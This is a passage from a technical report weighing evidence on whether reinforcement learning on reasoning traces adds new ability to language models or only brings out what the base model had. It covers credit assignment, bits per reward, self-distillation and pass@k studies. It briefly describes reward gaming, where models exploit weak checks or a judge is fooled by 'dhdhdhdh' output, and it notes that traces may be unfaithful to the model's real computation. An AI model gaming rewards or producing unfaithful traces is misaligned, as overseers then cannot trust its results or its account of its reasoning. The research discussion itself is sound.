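Proponents of brute force also argue that reinforcement learning could find a general way of thinking by searching through combinations of small procedures. A model learns many of these procedures, such as adding numbers or matching a pattern, while learning to predict text. A long trace can chain them together in many ways, using the written text as working memory, and reinforcement learning strengthens the chains that succeed. Intelligence may have a simple core, a compact procedure for working out how to solve new problems. Evolution produced the human brain without foresight, so on this view reinforcement learning could find the same core.

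Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that AGI is unlikely to be created the way evolution created the human brain. In the analogy he rejects, people write an outer algorithm, corresponding to natural selection, that automatically searches for an inner algorithm, corresponding to the brain. The search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm it finds is an AGI that needs no further help from the outer one.

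In reasoning-trace training, an outer algorithm updates the model based on reward, and the trained model then runs on its own as an inner algorithm. It is less clear which of the two determines most of how the model reasons. People designed the transformer, the pretraining and the update rule, and human text probably supplied many of the model's reasoning habits, but nobody specifies how those habits should combine over thousands of tokens.

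Byrnes first argues from history. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations. He writes that every well-known learning algorithm also came from people who understood what they were building. Automated search had at most adjusted a few settings, even for AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system whose learning algorithm had many parts.

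He also offers an explanation, which is more useful than the track record. Automated search suits algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little computation to run. For example, a computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, but nobody could write down all the information needed to recognise a truck. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out.

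How far this counts against reasoning-trace training depends on how soon a better way of thinking improves results. DeepSeek could run millions of attempts because each was a single trace. If a model starts trying small cases first and listing the approaches that have failed, any benefit appears within the same trace, and the next update can reinforce the habit. A new way of studying a subject might show its value only after weeks of work, and no developer could test millions of those. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger against a search for slow, lasting ways of learning than against a search for better ways to reason through a problem. He expects that reinforcement learning can learn a chain of reasoning just as it learns a sequence of actions. His main doubt is about systems that lack continual learning, meaning they cannot keep building new knowledge as they work.

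Defenders of brute force reply to the historical argument that reinforcement learning on language models is already better at discovering algorithms than any earlier automatic method, because it has produced ways of solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They add that the core of intelligence may be the easiest algorithm of its kind to discover, since evolution found it and the instructions fit in the human genome. If so, blind search may need to find a powerful learning algorithm only once.

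The point about Olympiad problems is a fair reply to the claim that the search finds nothing of value, although it leaves open how much of each method came from the base model. The point about the genome is weaker. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would take up less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for a brain are certainly compact, but compact things can be very hard to find. A random 100-bit password is short, yet guessing it would take about $10^{30}$ attempts. Evolution's success doesn't show that the search was easy either. Only beings with general intelligence can ask how it arose, so they will find that evolution succeeded in their own case however unlikely that was.

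The analogy with evolution has other weaknesses. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* criticises a related use of it, the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its training as human abilities outpaced natural selection. Pope argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. For example, genes change only between generations, while brains learn throughout life, and most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture allowed that learning to accumulate. A language model's pretraining text already contains much of what humans have accumulated, so the model may need far less search than evolution did. Evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce general intelligence, but it gives little idea of how much computation a language model would need to develop it.

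### When partial success earns nothing

The amount of search needed depends heavily on whether partial success earns a reward. If each step of the earlier twenty-step problem is a choice that the model gets right or wrong, improving from 50% to 90% accuracy on each choice raises its chance of solving the whole problem from about one in a million to 12%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success.

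| Chance of getting each choice right | Chance of getting all twenty right | Chance of a success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.006% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 5% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 52% |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | almost 100% |

Now suppose that a checker rewards the choices one at a time. The model needs two attempts on average to get each choice right, so it needs about forty for all twenty, compared with a million in the earlier search. The problem and the model are the same in both cases.

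If DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero only on this problem for the whole run, and the model had kept a 50% chance of getting each choice right, only about five of the 333,000 groups would have contained a success.

Training on easier problems first can help. A problem that needs only five of the same choices is solved on average once in 32 attempts, so a group of 64 attempts has an 87% chance of including a success. If training on such problems raises the chance of getting each choice right to 80%, some attempts at the full problem will also start to succeed. This works only if the easy problems require the same choices as the hard one, and if getting only some of those choices right is useful for something.

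The first premise says that a general learning procedure has no such useful parts. This seems wrong for some candidates. Checking a result helps even a model that never backtracks, and dividing a problem into parts helps even a model that never checks. A procedure made of habits like these can be learned in steps that each improve the model's answers. A scheme for revising one's own methods may have no such steps, because it could need ways to notice failures, invent alternatives and compare them before it improves a single answer. Nobody knows which description fits general reasoning better.

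### A task where half the work is worthless

Parity is an example of a task where partial progress doesn't improve the answer. The input is a list of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so someone who knows 49 bits out of 50 can do no better than guess. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) uses parity to study when reinforcement learning succeeds after pretraining has failed.

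They trained small transformers from scratch on two kinds of text. Short examples gave the bits and then the answer. Long examples also included the running products in between (the first bit, the first two multiplied together, and so on). Each running product takes only one multiplication, so the long examples are easy to learn from. Learning to give the answer directly is believed to require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of bits. A shallow transformer could represent the direct solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

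With 50 bits and a quarter of the examples long, pretraining on more than twelve million sequences left the model at chance when it always chose its most probable next token. It had nevertheless learned the right method. When the researchers sampled from it at random, it wrote out the running products a quarter of the time, and then it was right. The rest of the time it guessed. Overall it was right in about 62.5% of samples, because

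$$\tfrac14 \times 100\% + \tfrac34 \times 50\% = 62.5\%.$$

If $p$ is the share of long examples, a model that has written the first bit will continue with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and stop with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. When $p$ is below one third, stopping is more likely, so a model that always takes the likelier option stops after one token and gives the first bit as its answer. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold of about one third in their experiments.

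Reinforcement learning then took the model from chance to 100% after very few additional samples, and the answers grew from one token to fifty. The simplest version keeps only the correct attempts and trains the model on them. Every long attempt survives this filter, but only half of the short ones do, because they are guesses. The share of long attempts therefore changes from one round to the next according to

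$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The odds of a long attempt double in every round. A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. A share of one in a million would take only about nineteen rounds to pass it. The difficulty is getting the first long attempts. If the share were one in $2^{50}$, about fifty doublings would be enough, but the model would need around $10^{15}$ attempts to produce a single long one. If the share is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

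Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model made of linear predictors, pretraining followed by this kind of reinforcement learning solves parity efficiently, as long as the share of long examples does not shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows. The proof uses a reward that checks the whole trace. In their transformer experiments, GRPO also succeeded with a reward for only the final answer, although starting it too early in pretraining could produce longer answers that were still wrong.

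The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. When models multiplied two five-digit numbers, accuracy could rise from about 0% to 100% once reinforcement learning began. The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model trained on worked solutions for every problem. It then kept improving, and its later solutions looked different from those in the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model drew first on the fine-tuning data and then on its pretraining.

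This is good evidence against the strongest reading of the first premise. Search by outcome reward can quickly solve a task that gives no credit for partial answers, if the base model sometimes produces the whole method. The study's main assumption is that the data already contains correct and complete traces. It also uses the same task in both stages and includes no traces with mistakes. The researchers think it is natural to view internet text as containing rare but correct demonstrations, even of the most difficult tasks. That is plausible for most of mathematics, but less plausible for a way of reasoning that no person has written down, where the base model may have only the pieces and would have to assemble them by chance. The report later covers comparisons of trained models with their base models, which measure how much this limits training in practice.

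### When a shortcut earns as much

Reaching a general method is not enough if the reward is indifferent to it. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts uses a general method that succeeds at rate $a$, and the rest use a shortcut that succeeds at rate $b$. If training again keeps only the correct attempts, the odds change by the ratio of the two success rates:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

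In the parity experiment, the long method always works and guessing works half the time, so the ratio of their success rates is 2. If the shortcut succeeds as often as the general method, the ratio is 1 and the reward doesn't change how often the model uses each. The same is true of GRPO on average, since neither kind of attempt then scores above the group's mean. Other influences then determine which method the model favours. A penalty for long answers, for example, would favour the shortcut.

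A shortcut earns as much reward as a general method when the training problems don't distinguish between them. The model might remember an answer, recognise a type of question that always has the same kind of solution, or exploit a weak check. Suppose a shortcut solves every problem of a familiar type and no others, a general method solves 95% of problems of any type, and the model has to use one or the other throughout. In a set of 100 problems, the general method earns more reward if 90 are familiar, but the shortcut earns more if 97 are.

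In practice, a model can recognise the familiar type of problem and switch methods. Using the trick on the 90 familiar problems and the general method on the other ten gives an expected score of 99.5, better than using either alone. The reward therefore favours a mix, with the general method kept for problems that no trick covers. If the developer adds many more problems like those ten, the model may learn a trick for them as well.

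Training on varied problems favours general methods over narrow tricks. The model can practise a trick only on the type of problem it fits, but it can practise a general method on every type. If a training set has 1,000 types with ten problems each, a trick has ten chances to earn a reward and a general method has 10,000. The general method should then become reliable first, leaving less room for tricks to improve the model's results. The defenders' hope that broad training produces general reasoning depends on this effect, which requires new types of problem to arrive faster than the model can learn a trick for each.

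There is some evidence that language models had ended up with the narrower kind of skill. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, gave models algorithmic tasks in esoteric programming languages, which are deliberately odd and little used. An algorithm is the same in any language, so a model that understood it in general should need to learn only the new notation. They found that the models' reasoning overfitted to the training data and transferred poorly. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and the result does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The paper proposes using rewards earlier in training, so it is hardly an argument against learning from reward.

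An outcome reward can also fail to distinguish steps that produce the answer from steps that only accompany it. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) accepts that writing traces improves accuracy, but says that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. If a model can find an answer in a single pass, it gets the same reward whether the text before the answer is a real derivation or padding. On problems that need many successive steps and whose answers are hard to guess, a model that answers in one pass will usually be wrong, so the reward will favour traces in which the model uses the written steps to compute the answer.

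## How much a model can learn from one reward per attempt

Even when a model sometimes reasons in a better way, the only training signal is a single score for each attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish the steps that deserve the reward from those that don't, a problem known as credit assignment. The sceptics' second premise combines this with a separate objection, that a right-or-wrong score carries very little information however well the software distributes it across the steps. A method that fixes one of these problems may not help with the other.

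### Karpathy's objection

The best-known critic is Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. In October 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number.

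Karpathy said that people would never make hundreds of attempts at a problem, and that after solving one they review which parts they did well and which badly. Patel gave the example of a founder who learns after ten years whether her business has succeeded. She has learned a lot, but not by becoming slightly more or less inclined to repeat everything she did. Karpathy knew of nothing in the language models of 2025 equivalent to the way people review their work. He had seen papers that attempted it, and guessed that the field needed another three to five advances of that kind.

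Karpathy had made similar points on X. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he considered reward functions unreliable, easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. In a post summarised in *Missing learning loop for LLMs* (2025), he added that a single final score loses more information as tasks get longer. He suggested "system prompt learning" as one alternative, in which a model keeps lessons as text in its context instead of as changes to its parameters.

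Karpathy still prefers reinforcement learning to earlier methods. In the interview he said that "everything that we had before it is much worse", because those methods only imitated people. Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers but no expert demonstrations, and it can find solutions that a person might never think of. In his review of 2025, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy credits RLVR with problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning to people. His complaint is about waste, which matters less the faster the errors in credit average out.

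Suppose each attempt contains 1,000 two-way choices, only one of which affects the answer, and the model gets that one right half the time. Right attempts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Every attempt then pushes the decisive choice in the right direction, because successes make the good option more likely and failures make the bad option less likely. The pushes on the other 999 choices are random. Averaged over 64 attempts, they mostly cancel, and each is about one eighth as large as the push on the decisive choice. Together, though, the 999 random pushes (combined as the square root of the sum of their squares) move the model about four times as far as the useful one. Averaging over about 1,000 attempts would make the two equal.

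In this simple case, the noise slows learning but doesn't send it in the wrong direction. The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the attempts. If attempts are twice as long and contain twice as many irrelevant choices, the software needs twice as many of them to get an equally clear signal, and each takes twice as much computation to generate. Averaging over more attempts also doesn't remove wrong turns from which the model always recovers. These don't change the success rate, so a reward for the outcome doesn't discourage them.

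### Counting the bits

No method of distributing a score can get more information out of it than it contains. In information theory, an event with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so rare events are more informative and the result of a fair coin toss carries exactly one bit. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a success carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure carries $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in one verdict:

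$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information in one reward reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. The text of the attempts adds no information, because the model generated it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a group of $k$ attempts, which provides at most $k$ times the useful information in one reward, however long the attempts are.

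Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, which shows the model the right answer. A supervised model can learn that "The sky is" continues with "blue" by seeing the word. A model learning from right-or-wrong rewards would have to guess, and an untrained one might try about 100,000 other tokens first. If the answer is one token and the model gives it probability $p$, seeing it provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information.

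| Chance that the model is right | Bits from a right-or-wrong verdict | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.014 |

A model learns more from each verdict in the lower half of the table, but Patel argues that a model starting from nothing spends nearly all its training in the upper rows, because each tenfold improvement in its success rate takes about the same amount of computation. This is a good explanation of why nobody teaches a language model to speak by reinforcement learning. The argument applies less to reasoning-trace training, which begins after pretraining has brought the model to the middle of the table for many problems.

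Developers can also raise the ceiling by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. It is about twelve times higher for problems the model solves half the time than for problems it solves 1% of the time. Buyers of RL environments who wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2 or 3% were accepting a ceiling of 0.14 to 0.19 bits per attempt at the start, which would rise as the model improved. Patel suggests that self-play worked so well in games partly because an opponent of nearly equal strength keeps the chance of winning close to 50%. But choosing problems this way cannot raise the ceiling above one bit, and it does not help developers make a model reliable, because going from 99% to 99.9% means training where almost every verdict is the expected one.

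### Ord's factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000

The difference is much larger per token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the research group Oxford Martin AIGI. He estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

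Ord estimates that in pretraining, picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11. Once pretraining is well under way, the context makes the next token more predictable, and he puts the figure at about 3. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens. This also gives 3 bits per token.

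A text of 10,000 tokens therefore offers about 30,000 bits, even late in pretraining. A reasoning attempt of the same length, with a right-or-wrong reward, offers at most one bit, so the text offers at least about 30,000 times as much. If the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, each attempt offers about 0.08 bits, and the text offers about 370,000 times as much.

Ord considers 10,000 tokens per attempt a reasonable figure for early reasoning models, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 per AIME problem and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Tasks that involve tools take far more. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. With this allowance, o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of those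 tokens. If so, training on such tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens written.

The upper end of Ord's range is a round figure based on a guess about unpublished token counts. At 3 bits per token, million-token attempts give a ratio of 3 million. Generating text token by token also takes much more computer time than processing existing text, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. Ord counts a token the same in both kinds of training, so a comparison by hours of computer time would look even worse for reinforcement learning.

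These numbers are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may learn less than they allow, and a reward with partial marks could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters to anything. He still expects a ratio this large to have practical effects. His best guess is that models still gain great depth in the tasks they train on but lose breadth. DeepMind's Go system was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Similarly, reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and software, which their developers chose to train on. The bit count fits this hypothesis but does not establish it, because it doesn't show how widely a model can apply what it learns from each bit.

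### What a few bits can change

A model can improve a lot from little reward information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose fivefold over 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits of reward, or about 660 kilobytes. By comparison, the base model's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens had supplied about 44 trillion bits, at Ord's rate of 3 bits per token.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines tested how much a model needs to change. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 1, its smallest standard form, it trains about 3 million parameters for a model with 8 billion. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward. They predicted that rank 1 could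 easily store this much information, and it matched the peak performance of training all the parameters. In a larger experiment with harder problems, LoRA and full training improved performance almost identically, and both produced backtracking and self-verification.

Morris and colleagues went much further. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model of 7.6 billion parameters on 7,500 school word problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Fixed random matrices converted these numbers into changes across the network. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and to 95% with 120 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. On six harder sets of problems, training 196 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 53.2%, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

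Their explanation is that a reward helps to separate what matters from what doesn't. Over many attempts, features that contribute to success correlate with high rewards, while the effects of incidental wording cancel out. A written solution doesn't mark which features matter, so a model that learns by imitation has to absorb the phrasing along with the method. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a similar argument about pretraining, which provides many bits, but mostly about things other than success at the task. This is compatible with Karpathy's complaint about noise, because the reward does measure success, but the software applies it to thousands of tokens that may have had nothing to do with the result.

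The reply works only if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. Twenty-six bytes are not enough to store a new approach to mathematics, so the Qwen model must have been able to do most of the reasoning beforehand. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it may have met similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed larger updates for the same benefit. Training only 196 numbers gave a Qwen model specialised in mathematics less than a third of the gain from full training. The strongest evidence against the second premise is therefore also evidence for the third, that training mostly elicits abilities the model already has. Even according to the 2026 essay, reinforcement learning "still faces a fundamental paucity of bits" and could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the target task, so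 that the model starts with some successes and has less to learn.

A small update can evidently hold an improvement that is hard to find by training on the reward alone under the same size limit. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) wanted updates of only a few kilobytes, but found that running RLVR under that limit often gave poor results because the reward was sparse. They first trained a model without the limit, then transferred what it had learned to a tiny update by supervising every token.

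### Scoring the steps

Rewarding each step would help with both problems. Ten verdicts can carry up to ten bits, and each applies to a short passage. Patel asked why this had not replaced outcome rewards. Karpathy answered that a simple program can compare a final answer with the key, but it is not obvious how to grade a partial solution automatically. Language models can do the grading, but they have billions of parameters, and the model in training almost always finds outputs that they wrongly score highly.

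Karpathy recalled a training run in which the reward suddenly became perfect. The model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to mark that string wrong, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy estimated that such a judge might last for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since DeepSeek used preference rewards for 400 steps. However, DeepSeek's judge assessed whole answers, and the company stopped at 400 steps to avoid the same problem.

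A value function, like the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward, can also provide an earlier signal, because a sudden fall in its prediction indicates where an attempt went wrong. Value functions were standard in older reinforcement learning, but according to the 2026 essay, they tend to do worse than simple methods like GRPO with language models.

### Learning from written feedback

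Many checkers produce more than a score. A failed program comes with an error message, and a human reviewer can say which paragraph is wrong. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge critique each first attempt before the model tried again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this exchange improved the second attempts but hardly changed the first ones, which is a problem because users rarely supply a critique. The researchers therefore tried two other methods: training the model to give its corrected answer straight away, and training it to predict the critique. Both outperformed standard GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

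Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to assign credit within an attempt. In their method, SDPO, the model answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$. The software then puts the feedback in front of the same model and calculates how probable each token of the original answer now is. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

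A token that the model would still write after seeing the feedback gets an advantage near zero, and one that it would now avoid gets a negative advantage. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback is that the list should leave out $n$. The tokens that set the end of the range then get negative advantages. This is close to the review that Karpathy said was missing, and it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

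SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on 131 programming-contest problems from early 2025 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. To find out why, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token again received the same number. The averaged version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method, so the written feedback and the finer assignment of credit each contributed to the gain.

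In a second set of experiments, on science questions and tool use, the checker returned only a score. SDPO gave the model one of its own successful attempts as feedback on the failed ones. SDPO's average accuracy was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO remained ahead in biology. This comparison is the most informative for the second premise because both methods received the same kind of right-or-wrong verdict from outside. SDPO did better by using the model's existing knowledge to locate where a failed attempt departed from a successful one. At least on these tasks, GRPO's lower accuracy was not due to the number of bits in the verdict.

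SDPO can also learn before its first success, because error messages differ from one failure to the next, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures. On programming problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

Hübotter and colleagues describe the single reward as a severe bottleneck. Their results support Karpathy's point about GRPO but weaken the case for extending it to reinforcement learning in general. With SDPO, the model still learns from its own attempts and from automatic checks, so a defender of scaling can reasonably count the method as a refinement of reinforcement learning. But SDPO depends even more on the base model than GRPO does, because the model has to work out what went wrong in its own attempts. Its advantage over GRPO shrank on smaller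 models, and it did worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters.

Self-distillation has also done badly in mathematics. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems. GRPO raised the model's AIME accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions as feedback lowered it by about 40%.

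The researchers trace the damage to the teacher's confidence. On 100 problems of moderate difficulty, the model used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps" about 182 times per response when it worked unaided, and about 9 times when it could see the solution. Training a model to imitate the second style teaches it to write as if it knew the answer. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The unaided responses left AIME accuracy at 51%, while the solution-guided ones reduced it to 20%.

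Hübotter and colleagues had seen it as a benefit that hesitation words such as "Wait" disappeared. In their example, a GRPO-trained model writes "Wait" 25 times on a chemistry question and gets it wrong, while the SDPO-trained model gives a correct answer one-seventh as long. Kim, Luo and colleagues suggest that both observations can be right, because a model can do without the hesitation on a narrow range of tasks but needs to keep alternatives open on varied and unfamiliar problems.

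*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, September 2026) also gives reason for caution about a related method, in which a frozen copy of the model sees a reference solution and supervises every token. Across three Qwen models in their reasoning mode, the method lowered average accuracy on competition mathematics from 53.5% to 50.7% and made responses 18% longer. Accuracy rose to 56.2% when the model practised with its reasoning mode off and the copy had it on. It still reached 55.4% when the copy saw no solution, so most of the gain came from the copy's style of reasoning. More training steps generally made results worse.

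The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and self-distillation may work better in larger models that judge their own mistakes more accurately. But so far, the number of bits of feedback has been a poor guide to which method works. Feedback from the reference solutions covered every token but did harm, because much of it described how to write when the answer is already visible. GRPO's single reward per attempt at least measured whether the model could find the answer without seeing it first.

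## Whether training adds reasoning ability or brings out what the base model had

Tiny updates, self-distillation and ordinary GRPO all work best when the base model can already do most of the task. The sceptics' third premise is that training makes a model reliable at what it could already do and adds little else. Researchers have tested this premise by giving base models and their trained versions the same problems, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each.

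### Where elicitation ends

A base model could in principle write any trace, including every correct solution, so training would never add anything if any nonzero chance of success counted as ability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a practical threshold. It counts a question $x$ as accessible to a model if $s(x) > \epsilon$, where $s(x)$ is the chance that one attempt is correct and $\epsilon$ reflects how many attempts someone can make. A model given $n$ attempts will rarely solve a question if $s(x)$ is far below $1/n$.

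Training elicits an ability if it raises the success rate on questions that were already above the threshold $\epsilon$ for the base model, and adds an ability if it moves questions from below the threshold to above it. Which of these applies depends on the choice of $\epsilon$. A solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts is new to a user who can make 100 attempts, but not to a researcher who can make 100,000. The definitions also cover only which questions a model can answer, not how it answers them, so if training produced a much better method for a question the base model could already solve, that would still count as elicitation.

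Pass@k is the usual way to apply such a threshold. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Since nobody knows $p$, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all incorrect. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

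Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average of A and B | Trained model, average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the eleventh attempt, so the trained model is better for getting a single answer, and the base model is better for someone who can make many attempts and check them reliably. Training could make the model lose its ability to solve B because no attempt succeeds in 92% of groups of eight attempts at B, so B seldom contributes to an update. Updates from problems like A also keep changing the parameters that the rare solution to B depends on.

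A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. If it fails $n$ times in a row, one can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about $3/n$, which is 0.3% for 1,024 attempts.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues (April 2025, revised November 2025) found the pattern in this example across a wide range of open models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained by GRPO. They used six collections of problems, from school word problems to AIME, and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem, depending on the collection. They also tested two trained models on programming and one on questions about images, but compared these with models that had already had some fine-tuning.

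With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better on every test. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results, one of them from *DAPO*, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME but lost the lead as the number of attempts grew. The results were similar on programming and visual problems.

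The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had missed. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, a trained model solved one problem that its base model had missed and failed four that the base model had solved. The researchers also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. These answers were among the base model's more probable outputs, though the researchers checked this on only two AIME problems.

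Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and 821 others to see how coverage changes during training.

| Stage | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
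| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the last 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on the others, and coverage on those other problems fell by more than four points. At 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so some of the lost coverage may come from overfitting to a small set. That would be a flaw in this experiment and others like it, which developers could avoid by training on far more problems.

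Changing the algorithm made little difference. After training with each of six methods, including PPO and GRPO, one-attempt accuracy on the other problems was still more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. Even if the base model sets a ceiling, the trained models were well below it.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's traces, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model by a wide margin, however many attempts the models were given. The network was therefore large enough to hold more reasoning ability than reinforcement learning had brought out. Distillation also passes on whatever the teacher gained from reinforcement learning, so the result counts somewhat against the view that reinforcement learning never produces anything new.

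Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They suggest that the space of possible traces is too large to explore without the base model's tendencies, but that these tendencies also keep the search close to what the model already does, because attempts that stray far from them are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. Raising the number of attempts per problem from eight to 32 improved coverage slightly, and they leave open whether larger-scale training could pass the base model. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, where the paper was a runner-up for the best paper award, Yang Yue reported that the conclusion still held in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a model he described as near the frontier and trained purely by RLVR. He said only that RLVR in the open-source community may not yet have produced anything like AlphaGo's 37th move, which no human had taught it.

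### Lucky guesses

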